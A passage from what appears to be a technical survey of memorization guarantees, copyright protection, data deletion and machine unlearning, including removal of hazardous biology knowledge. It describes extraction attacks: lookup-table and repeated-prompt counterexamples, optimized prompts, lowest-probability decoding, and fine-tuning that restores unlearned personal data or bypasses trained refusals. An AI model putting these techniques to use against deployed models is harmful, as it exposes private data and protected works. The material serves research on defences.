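Suppose two models are identical except that each has memorized a different poem, which it recites half the time. Then d is 1/2 and k is 1 bit. The combined model never recites either poem, because it uses the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which is 0 for each poem. Even when d is 0.99, k is only 6.6 bits, which is small compared with the improbability, in bits, of a long passage.

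The method fails for a poem with a copy in each half. Suppose both models recite it half the time and agree on everything else. The smaller probability is then also a half, so the combined model recites the poem half the time too. The formula gives k = 0, which looks like perfect protection, but neither model is a real comparison model because both were trained on the poem. If no work occurs in more than m documents, the developer can split the data into m + 1 parts, train a model on each, and take the smallest of the m + 1 probabilities, since at least one part must lack the work. A poem quoted on fifty web pages would need 51 parts, each with about 2% of the data.

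Nobody can list every possible answer to find the smaller probabilities, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version that draws a complete answer from an ordinary model and discards it if that model makes it more than 2ᵏ times as likely as q₁ or q₂ does. They tested this on a model that generates tiny photographs, after adding many copies of two images to its training data. The ordinary model reproduced both images. With k set to 500 bits, the system discarded 3.5% of its samples, and none of 2,000 images that it let through was a copy. Exact copying remains extremely unlikely even at this high threshold, because a photograph of this kind has a probability of roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, but this estimate doesn't cover close likenesses.

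### Combining the models one word at a time

Because language models choose one token at a time, q₁ and q₂ can be combined at each token instead of over whole answers, but this gives much weaker protection. For example, q₁ may have memorized a passage and give each next word a probability of 99.9%, while q₂ gives it 10%. If all other words are treated as a single alternative, the smaller probabilities are 10% for the memorized word and 0.1% for the alternative, so after rescaling the memorized word gets 99%. Over 50 words, the combined model reproduces the whole passage 60% of the time, although q₂ alone would do so with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Each memorized word is about ten times as likely under the combined model as under q₂, a gap of 3.3 bits, and over 50 words these gaps add up to almost the full improbability of the passage under q₂.

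Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of failure in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*. They trained two copies of Llama 2 on separate sets of 3,000 mathematics abstracts until the models had memorized them. They then combined the two models word by word, using a variant that averages the logarithms of the probabilities. In the worst 5% of cases, the longest verbatim stretches averaged 342 characters for one set and 163 for the other. Their method, CP-Fuse, gives more weight to whichever model has assigned the lower probability to the answer so far. This reduced the figures to 56 and 49 characters. CP-Fuse still needs data that can be divided cleanly.

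*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by using a comparison model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The system blends this model's predictions with those of a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and limits how far the blend may move from the comparison model at each token. When the models agree on a token, the system saves the unused part of this allowance for later tokens. It also starts with a smaller allowance if the prompt itself looks memorized, like the opening line of a famous novel. At a setting that removed at least three quarters of the excess copying, 53% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were correct, compared with 9% for the comparison model alone.

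These practical results are good, but the formal guarantee is often empty. The allowance grows with every token, and the guarantee lets the system use most of it on one passage. Vijayavallabh worked out what the guarantee implies for a typical 50-token passage from a protected book, which the comparison model would produce with probability 2⁻²³¹. The table assumes a 200-token answer.

| Method | Allowance for the whole answer | Guaranteed limit on the chance of copying the passage |
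|---|---|---|
| Anchored Decoding, 0.7 bits per token | 144 bits | 63% |
| Anchored Decoding, 4.3 bits per token | 866 bits | None |
| Choosing the best of 64 drafts from the comparison model | 6 bits | About 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |

The chance can be as high as 63%, even though 144 bits is well below 231, because Anchored Decoding limits the average divergence. A model that recites the passage 63% of the time and otherwise behaves like the comparison model has an average divergence of about 144 bits. If the same allowance applied to the maximum divergence, the chance would be at most about 2⁻⁸⁶.

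In tests with nine pairs of models, where one model in each pair was trained to memorize protected passages, copying began only when the allowance per token reached about 0.9 to 1.2 times the passage's own bits per token. The guarantee for a 50-token stretch no longer held at less than a fifth of that allowance.

Vijayavallabh proposes the method in the last row. The comparison model writes 64 complete drafts, and a second program picks one. A text can be chosen only if it is among the drafts, so its probability is at most 64 times its probability under the comparison model, and k is log₂ 64 = 6 however long the answer is. AI judges found a reliable improvement over a single draft, but no reliable improvement from Anchored Decoding at 0.7 bits per token. Choosing among drafts can't add knowledge that the comparison model lacks, however. The method scored 19% on trivia questions, while Anchored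 Decoding scored 62% at a setting so loose that it simply ran the stronger model. If protected text has got into the comparison model's training data, choosing among drafts can also make copying more frequent, by a factor of up to seven in Vijayavallabh's tests.

### How a compliant model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) shows that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let people copy its training data word for word. One counterexample applies the split-data construction to an algorithm that trains an ordinary model and adds a lookup table. The table stores each training text under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the text, and otherwise it answers normally.

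Suppose Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* is in the first half of the data, and a user asks for rhyming advice about making one's way in life and coping with fear and loneliness.

- The model q₁ finds the description in its table and returns the book with probability 1.
- The model q₂ has no such entry, so it answers normally and would produce the book with some minute probability, say 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.
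- The smaller probability is therefore 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ for the book and 0 for every other text.
- Dividing by the total, which is also 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, gives the book a probability of 1.

The combined model recites the whole book in reply to a prompt that contains none of the book's lines. The theorem is still true because k depends on the prompt, and for this prompt k is 5,000 bits. A developer who published only the average k over ordinary prompts would miss the problem.

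A fixed k for every prompt prevents this if k is well below 5,000, but it doesn't prevent copying through a series of prompts. In Cohen's other counterexample, the comparison model answers every prompt with random bits. With k = 20, the real model can answer the prompt "1" with the first 20 bits of its training data, the prompt "2" with the next 20, and so on. The comparison model would produce the same 20 bits with probability 2⁻²⁰, so each answer is exactly at the limit. A user can recover a 100-character sentence with 40 prompts, and all the training data with enough prompts.

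A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct value of a chosen bit 53.6% of the time, and a user who asks about 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, while the general simulator condition limits all the answers together. Choosing among drafts limits the total over many answers because each answer adds at most 6 bits. For 38 answers, the total stays below the 231 bits of the typical passage. An attacker could reach this total only if the program that picks the drafts had access to the passage and helped encode it in its choices.

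These examples refute the definition, but they don't show that ordinary models behave this way, because nobody would deliberately train a model with such a lookup table. Cohen also discusses a more realistic attack on an image generator by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. Given only the original caption of a protected image, the generator produced a close copy 0.4% of the time. An attacker who asked repeatedly and kept the best match succeeded 13.6% of the time. With prompts optimized using the model's weights, the success rate rose to 8.5% for a single attempt and 77.4% for repeated attempts. The attackers tested a modified version of the method that discards samples much more likely under the ordinary model than under a comparison model. They kept a fixed share of the samples instead of setting a threshold, so the results are not conclusive for the original method.

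### Users who would not have copied anyway

A person can always copy a book without a model, by typing it out. Cohen therefore requires protection only for users who don't cause the copying themselves, and borrows the test from clean-room design. In a clean room, engineers build a compatible product from a specification of the original without ever seeing its code, so any similarities come from independent work.

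The definition compares two worlds. In the real world, a user with any prior knowledge sends a model any number of prompts and produces a finished work. In the clean-room world for a protected work c, the same user does the same with a model trained without c or anything derived from it, such as a copy, translation or parody.

A user is β-blameless if, in every clean-room world, their finished work has at most a β probability of being substantially similar to c or to any other protected work the training data gives no access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ probability of copying any protected work in the real world.

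The user who asked for rhyming advice is blameless by this test, because a model trained without the book would have written something else. But the real model outputs the book for this user every time, so its training method isn't clean. The definition also covers repeated prompts, because it depends only on the finished work.

Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if the dataset is "golden", which means that at most one item in it stems from any protected work. With privacy parameters ε and δ and N protected works represented in the data, the guarantee is

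κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

If ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ is ignored, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ respectively, which is more lenient than the formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user can achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so even the toast requires a β near the strict end of that range. Multiplying by N probably overstates the risk, since a user who writes about one subject is unlikely to copy works about others.

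The conditions are also hard to meet. To make a dataset golden, someone must remove duplicates and also decide which texts borrow protected expression from the same source. Cohen considers this feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data needed to pretrain a large model. A developer could fine-tune an existing model on golden data, but the theorem wouldn't cover copying of text the model had memorized before that. No one can check whether a user is blameless, not even the user. Cohen argues that people can be blameless because they manage to avoid copying every day, despite constant exposure to other people's work.

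### What copyright allows

Copyright law permits a lot of borrowing that a comparison with a model that never saw the text would rule out. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that anyone may use facts and ideas, and that the law sometimes allows people to use protected expression too. For example, the US Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew over their parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A model that had never seen the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a model whose output has to stay close to that model's couldn't write it either.

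The comparison can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could reproduce Goldsmith's protected expression. Because a comparison model trained on the same portraits could also reproduce it, the comparison could miss the copying.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that giving the comparison model for a song access to that song isn't enough to allow parodies. The real model must also stay close to the comparison models for all other works, so a parody remains possible only if the song has influenced those models too.

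Cohen agrees with all this but replies that nobody proposed to reduce copyright law to a formula. The clean-room definition is meant to set conditions sufficient to prevent copying, and it deliberately errs on the strict side. In the Warhol case, it removes the portraits along with the photograph. Cohen also accepts the objection of the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that defendants can't escape liability by showing they would have copied the same work from somewhere else. Near access-freeness is useful because it makes a model's output unlikely to closely resemble a work in its training data, but it is no defence in court if an output does.

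### From copyrighted books to confidential documents

A company with a confidential merger plan wants to protect the facts in it, whatever words a model uses. The event E in the bound must then include every answer that conveys the merger, and k must be much smaller than for copyright. Suppose a comparison model, asked to guess the takeover target, names the right company once in 1,000 tries. A k of 20 is harmless for a long passage, but here even k = 10 would let the real model name the company every time. With k = 0.1, it could do so at most 1.07 times in 1,000.

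The limit must also apply to the whole series of answers, because avoiding a secret uses very little of k in any one answer. The model that never gave its two-digit PIN as a random number would meet even a strict limit on each answer, but a few hundred answers are usually enough to reveal the PIN.

The comparison model must be trained without the plan or anything derived from it, including drafts, minutes, translations and emails that discuss it. If a newspaper has independently reported the merger, the article can stay in its training data, and the article's contents are then permitted knowledge. For copyright, Vyas and colleagues suggest training the comparison model only on data from before the protected text existed. This shortcut would also work here and avoids the search for copies, but the comparison model would also lack all public news since that date. The developer would have to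 supply that news separately, or the real model's knowledge of it would look like a leak.

If the plan is in a collection of files that an assistant searches when it runs, the comparison requires no retraining. *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) applies near access-freeness to an image generator that looks up pictures in a private collection. The comparison model is the public generator without the collection. For a company's assistant, the comparison model could be the same assistant searching only the files that the person asking may open.

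Both models receive whatever the user types. If an employee pastes the merger plan into the prompt and asks for a summary, the comparison model can summarize it too, so the summary reveals nothing that the employee didn't supply. A journalist may have only the plan's title, or a rumour about the buyer. The comparison model can repeat the rumour but has no basis for confirming it, so the real model is not allowed to confirm it either. Testers should try such prompts, because Cohen's lookup table shows that a description of a text can be enough to retrieve all of it.

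Under Cohen's definition, a journalist who is determined to extract the plan still counts as "blameless" if the same questions would get nothing from a model that never had it. A clean training method would therefore protect the plan's wording from deliberate attacks as well as from honest users. To protect the plan's facts, the company would have to replace the test of substantial similarity with a test of whether the finished work discloses them.

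## Deleting one person's data

A developer can leave a text out of training only if it knows to do so beforehand. People often ask for deletion after a company has stored their data, shared it or trained a model on it. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives them a right to deletion under certain conditions, and California has a similar law. Neither law specifies exactly what state the company's systems must be in afterwards. Deleting a file may leave a gap in memory that shows the file's length, and a model trained on the file may have memorized its contents.

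### Leaving no trace

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) compares two runs of a system with three parties: a company that collects data, a person who will ask for deletion, and everyone else. In the real run, the person gives the company data and later has all of it deleted. In the ideal run, the person stays silent.

Let M be the company's memory at the end of the real run and V everything that everyone else has seen by then. M₀ and V₀ are the same things in the ideal run. The company is deletion-compliant if, for every distinguisher D,

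|Pr(D(M, V) = 1) − Pr(D(M₀, V₀) = 1)| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible. The condition must hold however the other people behave, including when they try to catch the company out.

Even a simple storage service must be designed carefully to meet the definition. Some data structures mark an entry as deleted but keep its contents. Garg and colleagues instead use a history-independent structure, whose layout in memory depends only on what it currently holds. A list always kept in alphabetical order is an example, because adding a name and then removing it leaves the list as it was. The service also needs to check who is making each request. If a stranger could store a note under Alice's name, her deletion request would erase that note too, and the stranger could tell from its absence that she had been a customer.

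The definition also requires complete privacy while the company holds the data. If the company shows Alice's data to Bob on Monday and deletes it on Friday, V contains the data and V₀ doesn't, so a distinguisher can tell the runs apart. Since the company can't know in advance who will ask for deletion, it has to hide every user's data from every other user from the start. Garg and colleagues defend this requirement because a company that passes data on can no longer ensure its deletion everywhere. They also offer a conditional version, under which a company may store data with a contractor that honours deletion requests itself.

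### A message board

Suppose Alice posts "I start my new job in March" on a public message board. Bob reads it and replies "Congratulations", and then Alice deletes her post. The board does not meet the definition above, because Bob's view contains a message he would not have seen if Alice had not posted.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that such a board can still honour deletion requests. They call the definition by Garg and colleagues strong deletion-compliance and propose a weak form based on a simulator. The simulator S receives V, the record of everyone else's dealings with the company, and must produce the company's memory:

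|Pr(D(M, V) = 1) − Pr(D(S(V), V) = 1)| ≤ ε.

Both terms now come from the real run, so it doesn't matter that Bob saw the post. The distinguisher receives V as well, which forces the simulated memory to fit what Bob saw. For the message board, the simulator works like this:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Go through the other users' dealings with the board in order.
3. When someone posts a message, add it to the list with the key that its owner would use to delete it.
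4. When someone deletes a message, remove it.
5. When someone reads the board, do nothing.

Here the simulator outputs a list containing only "Congratulations". After Alice's deletion, the real board contains the same list, provided its layout shows no gap where her post used to be. If the board secretly archived posts that nobody had read, the simulator couldn't reproduce them, and the board would fail the definition.

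The two forms differ only in what they require about privacy. Godin and Lamontagne prove that if a company meets the weak form to within ε₁, and nobody else's view depends on the deleted person by more than ε₂, then the company meets the strong form to within 2(ε₁ + ε₂).

The weak form can be too lenient, though. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that a board that keeps read receipts could also keep every post anyone has read, because the simulator can find those posts in the readers' views. Similarly, once a chatbot had told a stranger Alice's address, the company could keep the address permanently. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge that a company could pass by sending its whole memory to every user. They reply that they are only concerned with honest companies, but an honest company might keep read receipts for ordinary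 reasons.

Cohen and colleagues propose a third definition, deletion-as-control. After Alice deletes her data, it must be possible to explain the company's memory using only the messages other people sent and a plausible set of random choices by the company's software. The company must delete Alice's post, whether or not anyone has read it, but may keep a copy that Bob included in a post of his own.

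### The retrained model as the standard

A company that has trained a model on Alice's record must also deal with the model. The natural comparison model is one retrained from scratch on the same data without her record. Let learn(D) be the training procedure applied to a dataset D, and let unlearn be the procedure that removes record i from the finished model. Unlearning is exact if

unlearn(D, learn(D), i) and learn(D without i)

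have the same distribution for every dataset and every record. They are distributions because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Approximate unlearning requires the distributions only to be close, often in the sense of differential privacy, with the parameters ε and δ.

Retraining without the record is an exact method, but for a large language model it takes about as much computation as the original training. A developer can reduce this by training separate models on separate parts of the data and retraining only the one that had the record. Most methods for language models adjust the finished model instead, and nobody has proved how close they come to retraining. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the deleted records, making the right answers less likely. Other methods add training on data the model should keep, to preserve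 unrelated abilities, or train the model to reply "I don't know".

Differentially private training can make unlearning unnecessary. If Alice's record has hardly any effect on the model, the company can delete the record and leave the model unchanged. Garg and colleagues show that, apart from small extra terms, one deletion then adds a distance of at most ε, and k independent deletions add at most kε. With ε = 0.01, ten requests add at most 0.1. VaultGemma's ε of 2 gives a much weaker guarantee, allowing a distance of up to 0.76 for a single training sequence.

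Exact unlearning and deletion-as-control differ most when many people ask for deletion. If everyone in the dataset asked, exact unlearning would require a model that had learned nothing from any of them. Under deletion-as-control, a company with a differentially private model could keep using it unchanged. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable because the model never depended much on any one person's data.

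### Weights, outputs and scores

Researchers compare an unlearned model with a retrained one at three levels. If the distributions of their weights are close, so are the distributions of anything computed from the weights, including the answers to every prompt. Comparing two individual sets of weights is much less informative, because two models retrained on the same data from different starting points can have very different weights. A model's weights may also change only slightly when it memorizes Alice's postcode.

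Close outputs on every prompt protect the person's data from customers, who see only the replies, but not from someone who has the weights. Some unlearning methods edit the user's prompt or adjust the model's next-word probabilities after it computes them. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that these methods leave the original model intact, so anyone with access to it can recover the information immediately.

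A benchmark score covers only the benchmark's prompts and reduces the answers to a number. Two models could each answer 30% of the questions correctly, but their correct answers could be about different people.

Complete access to the finished model doesn't prove how the company made it. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a program starts with a random string of bits and, whenever someone sends it a message, flips its bits wherever the message has a 1. Suppose it starts with 0110 and Alice sends 1010, so it ends with 1100. It would also have ended with 1100 if it had started with 1100 and Alice had sent nothing. Both starting strings were equally likely, so the final string is no evidence of what Alice sent, if anything.

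In the same way, a set of weights could come from training with Alice's record and one series of random choices, or without it and with another series. Exact unlearning is therefore a property of the procedure, and an auditor needs the code, the data and a record of the random choices to check it. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell whether another computer held a copy of Alice's record. Garg and colleagues accept that a company can't generally prove that it has deleted something, and write their definition for companies that want to know whether they are deleting data correctly.

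However, a single model can provide strong evidence that deletion failed. Canadian postcodes alternate three letters with three digits, which allows about 17.6 million combinations. If a model gives Alice's exact postcode and no remaining record suggests it, the answer is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

### Tests with invented authors

Researchers can't usually retrain a large model, so they test unlearning on smaller models with invented facts. TOFU, published in 2024, contains 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. A developer fine-tunes one model on all the authors and another on, say, 180 of them, then tries to make the first model forget the remaining 20.

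According to *K-Bench* (2026), TOFU first computes a truth ratio for each question about the deleted authors. This ratio compares the model's probability of giving wrong answers with its probability of giving the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the model that never saw these authors. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A very small p-value indicates that the models differ.

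The comparison with a retrained model makes TOFU similar to a simulator-based definition, but a passing score is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose an unlearned model matches the retrained one perfectly on 19 deleted authors but retains everything about the twentieth. Only 20 of its 400 truth ratios differ from the retrained model's, so the largest gap between the two distributions is at most 5 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.7 or higher. That is far above the usual pass mark, so the model would pass with all of the twentieth author's data still in it.

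MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, separately checks whether the model can still recite deleted passages, whether it can answer questions about them, whether a membership test shows they were in the training data, and whether the model is still useful. It also tests how well the unlearning method handles larger deletions and repeated requests. *K-Bench* objects that both benchmarks test the model through a single output channel and count unlearning as successful once that channel stops leaking.

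Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested unlearning with questions in another language. They first compared seven methods in English on three models, with a pass mark of p > 0.1. Only their own method, UNLEARN, passed on all three, with p = 0.257 on Llama 3. Gradient ascent left Llama 3 with no measurable usefulness and a p-value of about 10⁻²², lower than the 10⁻¹⁵ of the model before unlearning. Damaging the model doesn't bring it closer to the standard, because a model that never saw the deleted data would still write normal sentences.

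After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed on the same facts in Hindi script. Translation errors are unlikely to explain this, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of 400 Hindi items. A low p-value shows that the model's answers differ from those of a retrained model, but doesn't necessarily mean that a user could extract the facts. Still, a pass in one language doesn't guarantee a pass in another.

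### Whether the tests detect retained data

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) evaluates the tests themselves, using models known to have been trained with or without the deleted records. It rates each test by the probability that a randomly chosen model trained with the records scores higher than a randomly chosen one trained without them, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies this approach to 20 tests, using 30 models trained on the records of 20 TOFU authors and 30 trained without them. A test may pass this check and still miss a record that an unlearning method has hidden, so the study also measured whether each test's scores on 150 unlearned models held up when the researchers stored the weights with less precision or briefly trained the models on the deleted records again. The study's own test, which uses the values computed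 inside the network, ranked first. Most of the others use only the answers or their probabilities. All the models had one billion parameters and the TOFU authors were fictional, so the ranking may not hold for larger models or real people.

Hu and colleagues looked for retained data that ordinary questions don't reveal. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B until it answered every question about these people exactly, then used five methods to remove one kind of information about some of them. They also trained a comparison model without the deleted facts. The forget score runs from 0, when every answer is right, to 1, when every answer is as wrong as the scale allows.

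A version of gradient ascent got a perfect forget score on postcodes because the model replied to the questions with nonsense. The researchers then gave the model the start of the answer and, at each position, picked the letter or digit to which it gave the *lowest* probability. This recovered about 97% of the postcodes' characters. The unlearning method had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top. Similarly, an assistant that never gives its secret PIN when asked for a random number reveals the PIN by leaving it out.

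The same procedure recovered nothing from the comparison model, whose score on postcodes didn't change, so the attack was recovering information left over from the deleted records. The comparison model also shows that a perfect forget score is the wrong target, because random guessing gets about one postcode character in fourteen right, for an average score of about 0.93.

Another method trained the model to decline questions about the deleted facts. Here the researchers picked the *most* likely character at each position, but allowed only characters that fit the kind of information they wanted, so the model could no longer answer "I don't know".

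| Forget score | Blood type | Year of birth | Postcode | Social insurance number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ordinary questions | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| When the model could not decline | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.03 for the year of birth corresponds to an average error of about seven months. The method had taught the model to decline to answer without removing the facts.

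The forget sets were small, with 20 people for blood types and years of birth and only five for postcodes and insurance numbers. The attacker also needed to see the model's probabilities for individual characters, which an auditor or the user of an open model can do but most customers can't. Negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, resisted these attacks better, but some information about postcodes remained. When the researchers generated many candidate postcodes from the model's most likely characters, the best one was closer to the truth than the best of the same number of random guesses.

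Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 unlearning methods on real personal data from about 500,000 emails of the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public. They first tried a common membership test, which scored 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. A developer could take the low score after unlearning as proof of deletion, but the test had also failed to detect the emails before unlearning, when the model had certainly been trained on them.

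They then tried to extract the data by asking for it directly, putting examples in the prompt and fine-tuning the model. Most deletion methods had mainly changed the network's last layers and left the middle layers almost unchanged, so fine-tuning could bring the data back. Even with an improved method that also altered deeper layers, attackers recovered about 30% of the data this way.

Chen and colleagues also assumed, realistically, that a company finds only some of the private records it should remove. Unlearning those records made the model forget some of the others too. This forgetting was almost uncorrelated with who had emailed whom (−0.04), but strongly correlated with whether the records had pushed the model's weights in similar directions during training (0.73). A company therefore can't assume that deleting Alice's details will also remove her closest colleagues' details, or that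 it will leave a stranger's intact.

These studies show that several widely used methods hide personal data instead of removing it, and that common tests can miss this. They don't give a general failure rate. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how methods rank on privacy depends on the data, the model and the attack. It adds that scores are misleading when the model never knew the fact to be deleted, so testers should first confirm that the original model could produce it.

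### What other people's records still imply

Hu and colleagues chose information that is easy to separate, because one person's insurance number gives no information about another's. Many personal facts, however, can be inferred from other people's data. If both of Alice's parents have blood type O, Alice almost certainly does too. Suppose a model learned the blood types of all three and Alice then has her record deleted. A retrained model that still has her parents' records can infer her blood type, so the unlearned model is allowed to as well. The same is true of the voter whose party can be inferred from friends' records.

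The tester should check whether the unlearned model gets Alice's blood type right more often than the retrained model does, in any language and under any attack the tester can think of. A tester who instead counted every correct answer about her as retained data would fail even the retrained model.

Sometimes the remaining information comes from the person who asked for deletion. Garg and colleagues describe a user who registers under a real name and receives a pseudonym, which the company computes from the name with a secret function. The user opens a second account under the pseudonym and then deletes the first. The company can still recover the real name from the second account, but it cannot know that the accounts are connected. The definition requires the company to remove this information only if the user asks for both accounts to be deleted.

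Most of the information a language model holds about a person probably comes from text that someone else wrote. Godin and Lamontagne's definition covers only data supplied by the person asking for deletion, so it excludes material from other people, including defamatory posts and intimate pictures shared without consent. If Alice removes her website, the comparison model is still trained on the newspaper article about her. If a law gave her a stronger right, the comparison model would have to be trained without the article or any copy of it, much as for a copyrighted book.

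None of these definitions requires the company to remove what other records imply about Alice. To stop the model from inferring her blood type, the company would have to make it forget her parents' types, which her parents may want it to keep, or make it decline only questions about Alice. If the model works out blood types for every other family but declines for hers, users can tell that someone had her record removed, and strong deletion-compliance rules out this kind of trace.

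## Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model

To build a comparison model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, a developer has to decide which biology to leave out. This is harder than when Alice asks a company to delete her record, because the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is spread across thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages, most of which also help people who develop vaccines or treat infections. If the developer leaves out too little, the comparison model is itself dangerous and a real model that matches it perfectly is no safer, but a comparison model that leaves out too much can't help a doctor.

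*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes another difference from privacy. When developers unlearn personal data, the records to forget and the records to keep together make up the training set. When they unlearn a capability, they usually have only examples of what to forget and what to keep, and the model may have learned the capability from texts that nobody has labelled. The ideal result is a model trained on the same data minus everything directly related to the capability, which the paper calls an oracle model. This is the retrained model of the previous section, except that someone has to decide what counts as directly related.

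### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a practical way to decide which knowledge to remove. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four possible answers. Questions about the most dangerous knowledge would themselves help attackers, so the experts who wrote the test asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. In biology, the goal was to remove the expert-level virology that the questions cover while keeping general knowledge.

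Li and colleagues checked whether the published questions were a reasonable proxy by testing two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

They published an unlearning method along with the test. For each hazardous topic, they compared a model's internal values when the prompt said it was a novice with those when the prompt said it was an expert. They then trained the model to shift its internal values in the novice direction on papers about hazardous subjects and to leave them unchanged on Wikipedia articles. Later papers call the method RMU and describe it as shifting the values in a random direction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 25%.

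| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Yi 34B, before | Yi 34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP, computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

The small drop on MMLU hides a large one in virology, where the model also lost introductory knowledge that it was supposed to keep.

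Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. A simple classifier that read the model's internal values picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that draw out an answer failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50. They ran this search on only one biology question and one security question. Later tests showed that most of the knowledge was still in the model, although these results had suggested in 2024 that it was gone.

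A score near 25% is not good evidence of ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. Someone who knows no virology could therefore use this trick to beat the unlearned Zephyr by almost 17 points. A comparison model could learn such tricks from ordinary text, so an unlearned model that scores 29% may be further from it than one that scores 40%. As with deleted postcodes, the right target is the comparison model's score, not the worst possible one.

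### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further to see whether the removed knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it afresh. But the extra training may teach the model the facts again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that distinguishes recovering removed knowledge from learning it again.

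They first define what it means to remove a fact. If a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, its weights should have the same distribution as they would if the right answer had been 1949. In their notation, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be 0, where θ is the original model's weights, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the answer. This is the simulator condition applied to weights, with a simulator that never receives Y.

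The test estimates whether any information is left:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Learning when the WHO was founded doesn't help anyone date an unrelated treaty. So if retraining a model on one group of facts brings back a second, unrelated group, the model must have kept the second group and merely stopped using it.

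Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned came from historical dates, academic exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. This result applies to unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

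The 88% slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets some answers right. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, pure guessing would count as a recovery of 42%. A recovery of 88% would mean the unlearned model had still kept about four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

The results differed for random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had invented and taught to the model in a brief round of fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Tests with invented people, such as TOFU's fictional authors, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be for knowledge of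 biology.

The test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't measure a skill. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where anyone who practises on half the exercises gets better at the other half. Much laboratory work is probably similar.

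### Attempts to make unlearning last

Later work has mostly tried to slow the relearning of removed knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested well-known unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and found that none prevented relearning. The researchers retrained each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. The original model scored 51% on those 255, only five points more than always choosing the longest answer scores on the full test. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from learning how the questions are written.

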